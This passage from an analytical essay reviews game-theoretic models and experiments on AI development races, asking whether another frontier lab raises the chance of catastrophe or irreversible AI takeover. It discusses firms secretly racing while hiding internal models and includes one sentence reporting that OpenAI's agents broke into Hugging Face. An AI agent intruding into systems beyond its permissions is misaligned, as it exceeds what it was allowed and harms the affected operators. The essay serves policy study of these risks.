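An extra team lowers the risk only when capabilities are private. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At full enmity, a third team helps once µ passes about 5, and a fourth once it passes about 7.6, by which point the risk has already fallen to about 1.5 percent. So at full enmity, another lab lowers the risk only where it was already fairly low. According to the paper, more teams certainly make things worse at low µ, but its formula has an exception. If enmity is below one seventh, a third team lowers the risk at any µ, because teams that hardly mind losing barely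 react to another rival.

Today's labs look more like the public case. They release models every few weeks, and outsiders rank those models within days. Each lab can still hide what it hasn't released, so no lab knows its exact position in the race.

The no-information case is always the safest of the three, which surprised the authors. They thought in 2013 that it came close to describing AI research at the time, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The scaling laws made the returns to computation predictable, which has probably moved the field away from that case. In this model, discovering them would have raised the danger even if nobody had spent more as a result.

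Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study two states, and write k for a state's capability minus its safety. The first state's chance of winning is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0, a lead makes no difference and each state has an even chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives the state in front a 65 percent chance of winning. In the limit of infinite m, the leader always wins, as in Armstrong's model. A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the chance of winning by more.

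Luck also changes the effect of knowing about rivals. Two states that can see each other compete less if they find they are far apart, but drop their precautions if they find they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In the plotted case, public information is safer than private information below m = 6 and more dangerous above it.

Their historical examples include the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they didn't have, hoping to discourage the United States. The Americans couldn't see the real numbers, believed they were far behind, and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. The authors picked one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, so the cases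 illustrate the theory but don't test it.

Openness between labs can therefore raise or lower risk. When OpenAI publishes its models' perplexity, it may show that a rival is close and encourage that rival to hurry. But labs need to know where the others stand before they can agree to slow down, and a game in which each lab chooses separately omits this benefit of openness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

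### A fixed pool of resources split among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms' money and people instead of their capability. Each firm divides these scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. The paper finds that if the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry as a whole moves some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does.

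A much simpler calculation than theirs shows one way this can happen. Suppose several firms have equal, fixed budgets to divide between speed and safety. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed, and the chance of avoiding disaster is the share of its own budget that the winner spent on safety. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, two firms each spend 33 percent of their budget on speed, three spend 40 percent, four spend 43 percent and five spend 44 percent. The firms' motives are the same in each case, but when there are more firms, each one's spending is a smaller part of the total, so the same percentage increase in its spending on speed raises its chance of winning by more. If one of two equal firms spends 10 percent more on speed, its chance of winning rises by about 5 percent. If there are five firms, the chance rises by about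 8 percent.

The finding about a fixed pool applies directly to only some new labs. Researchers and investors who leave one lab to start another split the existing pool, but a founder who brings in money that would otherwise have gone into property or oil enlarges it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger depends on the number of firms. In a small field, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms spend some of them on precautions, but past a critical number of firms the effect reverses. Dziuda recommends both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three authors work.

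Below the same critical number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

A firm can rationally join the race even if its entry makes doom likelier, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, doom is worth −5, and four firms are racing with a 20 percent chance of doom. A fifth firm expects −1 if it stays out. If it joins, the chance of doom rises to 21 percent, but the firm gains a one-in-five chance of winning if doom is avoided, so it expects about −0.89. It therefore joins, although everyone would get 0 if all five stopped. A firm that argues "someone else would do it" in this way reasons correctly about its own interests but still raises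 the risk, because it ignores the hazard externality.

The model explains how executives can warn of extinction while building advanced AI. In the model, they might also sincerely ask for regulation, because a common rule would free every firm from the pressure to keep up. But an executive who only wanted to look responsible would make the same request, so the request alone is poor evidence of sincerity.

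In this model, one firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to more safety and less speed. Its competitors then have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. Anthropic's argument against slowing down alone reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that rivals respond differently. Rivals in the model also fear doom and would like to spend more on safety, so they do so when a competitor slows down. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger, or doubts that the promise will last, would pull ahead.

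In the paper's policy results, a publicly funded entrant that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly by encouraging private firms to be more cautious. A private lab founded for safety could claim the same role, but only if its rivals believe it will stay slow after investors have put billions into it.

### Imitation and the one lab that cuts corners

Both of these theories assume that labs calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that labs copy whoever is doing well. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Pairs of players repeatedly race through a series of development steps. They earn a small benefit at each step, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize.

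Each player follows one of three strategies. A safe player always takes precautions, which take time and money. An unsafe player skips them and works faster, but risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. A conditional player starts safe and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round. In each round there is also some chance that others discover a player's unsafe work, in which case the player earns nothing for that round.

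If the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way, and two thresholds follow from simple sums. Let an unsafe player work v times as fast as a safe one and suffer a setback with probability p. Two safe players get half the prize each. Two unsafe players also get half each, but v times as fast, and each keeps its half with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being safe if 1 > v(1 − p), or

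p > 1 − 1/v.

For safety to spread, however, it must do well against both kinds of opponent. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, which makes three halves, earned v times as fast and kept with probability 1 − p. Safety therefore spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

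If unsafe players work one and a half times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 percent. Between these thresholds, players would be better off if everyone were safe, yet imitation leads them to unsafe play. In the paper's simulations of 100 players, unsafe play took over when the risk was 60 percent, and the safe and conditional strategies took over when it was 90 percent. The conditional strategy has the same threshold as the safe one, so in a short race, threatening to respond to unsafe play with unsafe play does little to prevent it.

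Larger groups do worse. If each player has an independent 20 percent chance of being unsafe, a pair contains at least one unsafe player 36 percent of the time, a group of three 49 percent and a group of five 67 percent. Unsafe players work faster, so one of them wins even if everyone else is careful. If joint winners split the prize equally, the same payoff calculation gives an upper threshold of about 88 percent for three players and 94 percent for five, up from 78 percent for two. Each entrant therefore widens the range in which everyone would prefer safety but nobody keeps to it.

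Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should leave a short race alone when the risk is below the lower threshold, because the benefits of speed exceed the losses. That advice does not carry over to extinction. In the main model the setback hurts only the careless player. Sharing it among the players leaves the results for short races unchanged, but welfare is still measured by the players' average payoff, which leaves out losses to the billions of people outside the race. Few of those people would accept a 30 percent chance of catastrophe so that a lab could work one and a half times as fast. The mechanism by which one careless lab can undo the care of all the others does apply to extinction.

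When the final prize is very distant, the benefits earned at each step matter more, safe strategies usually prevail, and detection has a strong effect. Labs that believe AGI is close act as though the race were short, so this belief can make them less careful even if it's wrong.

### What the results depend on

In all these games, the typical entrant is as ready to cut corners as the labs already racing. Armstrong's teams differ in capability, but they share the same enmity, and safety slows them all equally. So the result that more labs mean more danger applies to an additional ordinary lab and doesn't refute a founder's claim that their lab would be unusual. The model also gives that founder little support. At µ = 1 and full enmity, a newcomer to Armstrong's race that committed to total safety would lose, so it wouldn't change the danger. To change the outcome, it would have to be willing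 to compete. Representing more realistic differences between labs requires richer models.

The risk also depends heavily on how much of the prize the winner keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong model by having every firm promise to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which affects behaviour in the same way as lower enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize and every firm regards the donation as 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity of 1 then acts like 0.625, and with µ at 1 the risk for two firms falls from 67 percent to 49 percent. The promise would be hard to enforce, since a company with AI that powerful might be able to obstruct the courts.

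Several labs already earn billions from the same market at once, which suggests that enmity is well below 1 in ordinary commerce. A lab that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting control of the world would see much more at stake, and OpenAI's founders feared that kind of control in 2017.

The models also assume that safety work only slows a lab down, but some of it improves the product too. Labs have a reason to do that work however many rivals they face, and a new competitor for the same customers may even encourage more of it. The models apply to precautions that customers don't notice, such as a long delay for testing or a decision not to train a system at all, and these may well matter most for extinction risk.

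Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also make some firms delay deploying AI so they can learn from their rivals' experiments. A race to the bottom arises when the advantage of going first leads firms to deploy too early. This becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike, although similar methods also leave labs with fewer independent ways to fail.

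In Armstrong's model only the winner can cause a catastrophe, so a lab in third place is harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption in an extension where both states' precautions affect the overall risk. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's. Overall safety is then a public good, which benefits everyone but which each is tempted to leave to others. In this version, a new lab can add to the danger even if it never comes close to leading. This is closer to the present industry, where OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any lab having won a race.

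## Models of speed over time, and of a more careful entrant

In the games described so far, each lab chooses its level of safety only once. Real labs work for years, learn about their systems as they go, and can change speed when a rival does. Several economists have recently modeled the race over time. Their models show more exactly what a lab gains by hurrying, and some of the results bear on whether an unusually careful newcomer would be an exception to the rule that more labs mean more danger.

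### How labs choose their speed in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The lab chooses only x, the share for capability research, which stays fixed for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

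Every lab's computing power doubles every six months, and a lab needs four times as much computing power for research to progress twice as fast. A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore finishes only four months later, in 22 months instead of 18.

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In the model it is

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

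Here h is the danger of running a system as capable as the present one, k is the danger of training a more capable one whose properties nobody knows yet, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise with capability. A year of safety research adds about one unit to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard H is the danger summed over the whole takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

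Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months spent with systems that are already dangerous. Gan's V, the value of a month, is the net amount by which H falls if every lab takes one more month. When labs put half their computing into capability research, V is 8.3 percent, so an extra month would lower H by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. V shrinks as labs slow down, so each further month lowers H by less.

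What stops labs from taking the extra month is mostly a contest. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. A lab that finishes at time T wins with probability

e^(−κT) / (the sum of the same term over all labs).

The number κ measures how much arriving early helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who tie with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together. N is the number of labs, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything at stake for everyone.

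Suppose one lab speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. It gets its money a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. It is also likelier to win, which raises its expected payoff by the fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. Against this, it adds V/N to the cumulative hazard, because in Gan's baseline each lab's system carries one Nth of the total danger. The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

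V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is a hurdle, the least that another month of delay must be worth for a racing lab to accept it. A common rule would move all the labs together, so none would gain a head start, and together they would take the whole danger into account. The rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits therefore sets V = r. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.25 percent under the common rule and about 8.3 percent in the race. The hazard externality accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the difference and the contest for 7.5.

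An additional lab raises both parts of the hurdle, because each lab then has one more rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller fraction of the danger. If the prize is worth three times B, the hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

| Case | Share of computing in capability research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
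|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Three racing labs | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five racing labs | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Three labs, with κ halved | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

In this model, the third lab does the most harm. The fourth adds only six points and the fifth adds nothing, because four labs already put all the computing they can into research. This result is an artefact of leaving revenue out of the model. A lab that put 95 percent of its computing into research would have none left for customers, and no company that depends on investors could run that way for long.

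The 6 percent figure comes from a rule under which capability research almost stops and the takeoff lasts nearly six years. A rule that added only one year would leave the risk at 47 percent, not far below the 53 percent for two labs racing without any rule. Halving the advantage of arriving early would lower the risk by about as much as that one-year rule. So the risk in this model depends heavily on both the number of labs and the advantage of arriving early.

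### What Gan's percentages rest on

The 75 percent for three labs is an input that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. In a worked example with three companies and a full-speed takeoff of a year and a half, the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent, or about 40 percent if regulators capped each company's risk. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

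Gan then chose κ, the strength of the contest, so that three racing labs would put exactly half their computing into research, the share he had assumed for a full-speed takeoff. Because nobody measured κ, the model can show how much the risk would change with the number of labs, given these starting points, but it cannot show that three labs are 75 percent likely to cause a catastrophe.

Gan also borrowed the estimate of what delay achieves, setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to the AI Futures Project's 40 percent. The group had attached that figure to a system of risk limits, not to a pause. If safety research produced no knowledge, V would be negative, and even labs acting together would have no reason to slow down. Anyone who doubts that safety research can make much progress before more capable systems exist therefore has reason to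 doubt the 6 percent too.

When Gan refits the model to a 25 percent risk at full speed, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent. By his formulas, the contest then only needs to be strong enough for a year's head start to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would push labs past the assumed 50 percent share even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though Gan notes that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. In this model, labs do not slow down when the estimated danger is lower, because they have less to gain by waiting, but racing adds less risk.

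How Gan models each lab's own danger matters more for the question of an extra competitor. The baseline divides the industry's hazard by the number of labs. A fourth lab therefore cuts every other lab's share from a third to a quarter and, at a given speed, adds nothing to the total. Gan did this to isolate the effect on incentives, but it understates the danger that a new data centre full of powerful AI systems would add.

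He also considers a variant in which each lab carries a fixed hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three labs, because the prize is a smaller part of what is at stake when more businesses survive, and each lab's hazard no longer shrinks as others arrive. A fourth or fifth lab makes the others slightly less hasty but still adds to total risk, because it is another place where a catastrophe can start. Total risk therefore rises with each added lab, from one to five. Gan gives no percentages for the race in this variant, but his formulas imply roughly 56 percent for two labs, 75 for three, 83 for four and 87 for five.

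Gan also holds safety effort fixed. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs would respond by raising their research share to 75 percent, the most they could, so the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Gan concludes that safety audits of the kind in the White House accord of September 2026 can lower the risk without slowing the race. But the model leaves out the pressure that a race to the top depends on, because its labs can't compete by being safer and customers can't reward them for it.

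The number of labs would stop mattering if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the whole industry forward and expose it to all the added danger, so every lab would want the same slow pace as under the common rule. Karpathy's worry about publishing beside a larger rival doesn't arise, because the labs in Gan's model have equal computing power. Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

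### Two firms that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose one speed for the entire takeoff. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause to racing at a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms face a hazard λ that can grow with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster ends all profits for both.

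A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. If both firms race, each one's profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace along the safety threshold, profits grow only at g(α − β), but the hazard is zero. With a constant hazard, racing together is the better deal for the firms when what they gain in growth exceeds what they lose to danger:

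λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

If its rival will race whatever happens, a leader that keeps to the safe speed gives up (1 − g)α in growth and avoids the hazard for a while. The leader does better to slow down alone if λ > (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this cutoff and the earlier one divide the possibilities into three ranges. They extend the result to hazards that rise with distance by converting them into an equivalent constant hazard.

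When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms can race in equilibrium, and a promise to pace forever would not hold. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between the cutoffs, either can be an equilibrium. In an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate of 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing 0.34, measured against current profits. Both firms would rather pace, but a firm that slows while its rival keeps racing does slightly worse than if it had raced too, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

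Anthropic's objection to unilateral restraint describes the middle range accurately, provided that rivals would keep racing anyway. It fails above the upper cutoff, where a firm benefits from slowing down even if its rivals don't. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they may race when the hazard is far higher than the rest of the world would accept.

The cutoffs also fall when safety progresses faster, so good safety research makes pacing easier to sustain and makes each system less dangerous. A careful lab could bring this benefit to the whole industry if its rivals can use what it learns. Patience and a higher hazard also favour pacing. But faster safety research doesn't guarantee pacing. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety progresses almost as fast as capability can.

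Pacing is harder when firms can hide their new models. Suppose each new model stays inside the company for a fixed time before the firm deploys it and its rival finds out. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can race in secret during that time. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm already has a lead and keeps it. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.7, the limit is 0.2. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, since neither firm wants the lead enough to run the risk.

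In Armstrong's game, by contrast, labs were safest when they knew nothing about capabilities. They could not respond to each other's choices, so learning that a rival was close could only tempt a lab to cut safety. When firms can respond, they can also use such knowledge to punish cheating, and a firm that expects prompt punishment has less to gain from cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could commit to revealing their internal progress, for instance by hosting resident evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests frontier models.

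Their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can stop but not restart. When each firm gets only very noisy information about the other, it learns that its rival has stopped too late to respond in time by stopping too, and racing until disaster becomes one of the possible equilibria. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that the other is rational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or never stop, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

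Both papers model exactly two firms, so neither shows what a third would do. Permanent pacing requires each firm to prefer it to a race, so their logic suggests that a single newcomer could break the arrangement if it were more impatient or more sceptical of the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the most capable firm's systems create danger, so a newcomer that stayed behind would do little direct harm.

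### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan tests unilateral restraint by making one of his three labs adopt the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent while its two rivals choose their own. The rivals reduce their shares too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction if all three labs followed the rule. Milder restraint, with a research share of 5 or 10 percent, achieves a similar fraction of the reduction from the corresponding common rule.

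Most of this improvement comes from the restrained lab's own system. By the model's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the rivals had not reacted, so their slowdown accounts for only about four of the eighteen points. With a third of the industry almost stopped, the risk falls by roughly a quarter as much as it would if everyone stopped.

The result implies that an existing lab would do some good by stopping, but it doesn't support the case for a careful founder to enter. With each lab's hazard fixed, the two racing labs carried a risk of about 56 percent before the third lab existed, practically the same as when the third has almost stopped. By holding back, the third lab only removes the risk its own racing had added, so in this model it would have done as well to stay out.

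Rivals may also be less likely to match a slowdown as the field grows. Gan shows that when one of N labs slows down a little from a level race, the others slow down too only if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to the ordinary business, is greater than N(N − 2). This always holds with two labs. The ratio must exceed 3 with three labs, 8 with four, and 15 with five. Below the threshold, the others speed up. A lab with hardly any chance of winning gains little from a head start, but when one of many rivals drops back, the remaining labs' chances improve and hurrying becomes more worthwhile. In the baseline the ratio is exactly 3, so with three labs the others don't respond to a small slowdown.

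These calculations omit research that makes everyone's systems safer, which safety-minded founders say is their main contribution. In Gan's other results, three racing labs carry a risk of 75 percent at the baseline productivity of safety research, 59 percent if it is one and a half times as productive, and 44 percent if it is twice as productive. Two racing labs carry a risk of 53 percent. A rough interpolation suggests that the third lab's arrival would have to make safety research about 70 percent more productive at every lab, including its own, for the world to be as safe as with two. That would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible in such a young field. The estimate depends on the same invented inputs as the rest of the model, and it would be lower if the third lab's entry sped up the others less.

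A newcomer could do better still if its caution made rivals more cautious than they were before it arrived. The publicly funded entrant studied by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues sometimes has this effect, but Gan's private labs do not.

### How much more careful an entrant has to be

Two illustrations with invented figures show what a careful entrant has to achieve. They differ in who can cause a disaster.

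Suppose first that only the lab that ends up leading can cause one. Let r now stand for the risk if an incumbent leads and the newcomer never entered, r′ for the risk if an incumbent leads after the newcomer has made it hurry, and s for the risk if the newcomer leads. If the newcomer leads with probability q, the risk after entry is qs + (1 − q)r′. This is lower than r when

q > (r′ − r)/(r′ − s).

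Suppose r is 20 percent, r′ is 25 percent and s is 15 percent. The newcomer's entry then lowers the risk by five points if it leads and raises it by five if it doesn't, so entry reduces the overall risk only if the newcomer has a better than 50 percent chance of leading. If it is one of three equally matched labs and leads a third of the time, its entry reduces the overall risk only if it raises the incumbents' risk to less than 22.5 percent.

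The formula also shows that a careful lab should be compared with what its rivals would have been without it, not with what they are after it enters, as is usual. Suppose a newcomer has a 22 percent risk, and its entry raises its rivals' risk from 20 to 25 percent. The newcomer could truthfully say it was safer than its rivals, but its entry would raise the overall risk above the original 20 percent even if it were certain to lead.

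Now suppose that any lab can cause a disaster, independently of the others. Two labs with a 10 percent risk each have a combined risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. Adding a lab with a 5 percent risk raises the total to 1 − 0.9² × 0.95, or 23 percent. The new lab's presence would have to cut each incumbent's risk from 10 to about 7.7 percent, a reduction of nearly a quarter, to bring the total back to 19 percent. A newcomer with no risk of its own would leave the total unchanged unless it influenced the others. If the lab with a 5 percent risk drove one incumbent out of business and took its place, the total would fall to 14.5 percent, so a careful lab does much more good by replacing an incumbent than by joining the race alongside both.

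A newcomer adds the most risk if the labs' risks are independent. If all the labs used such similar methods that one flaw would make any of their systems fail, the total risk would be close to that of the riskiest lab, and a safer entrant would add almost nothing. The leader-only case is also more favorable to entrants, but it requires the leader to stay so far ahead, or to use its system so effectively, that nobody else ever runs anything comparably dangerous. When labs are weeks apart, a follower soon has a system as capable as the leader's was. The second illustration is probably closer to the present industry, with some allowance for shared flaws.

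Both calculations treat the newcomer's own risk as settled. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason why it might not be. He models two players who each decide when to deploy an advanced AI, and assumes that more time for safety research makes it likelier to work as intended. A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra motive to deploy first, worth

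D × (own chance of safe deployment − rival's chance),

where D is the cost of a catastrophe. For example, let the prize be worth 1 and a catastrophe cost 10, and suppose a lab believes that its AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. The expected prize is then 0.8, before subtracting the cost of the investment, and the extra motive is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. The lab would have more reason to hurry out of concern for the world than for the money.

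Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap". The more the lab fears catastrophe, the more willing it is to deploy early, and if it believes its system is enough safer than its rival's, it would deploy one with no commercial value just to be first. Zarkesh likewise complains that distrust of competitors turns speed into a moral duty. If the lab really is safer, deploying first may well be right. But both labs can believe they are the safer one, when at most one of them is, and both can then deploy earlier than they otherwise would.

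Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, its rival deploys at that same moment, so waiting never delays deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down together, and greater danger makes that restraint easier to sustain. Tan also assumes that players believe in their own superiority, without explaining why they do. The model gives the level of AI value at which a player would deploy, but not the date.

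Still, a modest loss of caution would matter. In the leader-only illustration, if hurrying raised the newcomer's own risk from 15 to 18 percent, the newcomer would need a 71 percent chance of leading instead of 50 percent. If its risk rose to 20 percent, no chance of leading would be high enough.

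## Experiments with people and evidence from other industries

In the formal models, labs either calculate well or copy whoever is doing well. People in a real competition may panic, trust one another or ignore the odds. Researchers have therefore put volunteers into invented AI races, asked experts to role-play such races, and measured what happened in older industries when competition grew. This evidence helps show when people under competitive pressure cut corners, but none of it involves a danger of extinction, and little of it isolates the effect of one more competitor.

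### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned an AI race into an online game. Han had also worked on the earlier model in which labs imitate successful rivals. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 338 in the main analysis. Each player ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player.

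In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move advanced a company one step, and an unsafe move advanced it one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

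A winner who had made unsafe moves could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but the setback never hurt the other player. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

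The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, so they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe play. But players chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time at both levels, and their gambling choices did not predict unsafe play.

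Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that controls for players' characteristics and paired players' influence on each other. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

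The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. As in Armstrong's model, even the smallest lead wins. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also plays safe throughout will tie and earn 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even when the maximum is 90 percent, and so expects about 99 points. But if both players are unsafe in every round, each expects only about 7. Both players therefore do much better if they both play safe than if they are both always unsafe, but each can do better still by making one unsafe move while the other plays safe.

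After these null results, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. If a player's own last move had been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just played unsafe (a regression coefficient of 0.64). That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe move to about 66 percent. The type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a ratio of only about 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

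The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe move, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When the player's own last move had been unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again. A simpler regression that doesn't separate these situations shows no tendency for trailing players to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all these patterns are only associations, because each move depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

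If labs do copy one another's carelessness, an entrant that cuts corners could make its rivals less careful. But a careful entrant could also make them safer, since players were safer after an opponent's safe move. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger with more competitors, because every race had exactly two players. It also leaves out the harm one lab's recklessness could do to everyone else, since reckless players risked only their own money.

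### Other contests for a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier contest experiments and report that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner gets more of the prize. An additional contestant lowers the average chance of winning, so these results suggest that people would take more risks in a larger field. In Armstrong's model with private information, such risks did little harm because weak teams rarely won, but they would be more dangerous if any lab, not only the winner, could cause a disaster.

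Tiokhin and Derex studied carelessness more directly in *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (2019). Their players could gather more evidence before guessing an answer, or guess early to beat a rival. Players who faced competition gathered less evidence and guessed less accurately. This shows the effect of gaining a first rival, which is a bigger change than a fourth lab joining three.

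### Acting out an AI race

Role-playing games allow more competitors and much richer choices. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version after 30 events. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew lessons from 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 with four or more sides each. Its evidence comes from structured questioning of the three senior facilitators, who had overseen almost 200 hours of play.

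The facilitators said that companies in the game generally ended up racing. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, which fits better with the assumption that any lab can cause a disaster than with the assumption that only the leader can. Countries that were losing sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Companies usually cooperated only when governments made them, and players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down.

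These observations are weak evidence that competition causes carelessness. The designers built the game around conditions resembling a race, partly to make players aware of catastrophic risk, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The facilitators also reported their impressions rather than counts of what players did, and they didn't compare games with different numbers of companies to isolate the effect of adding one.

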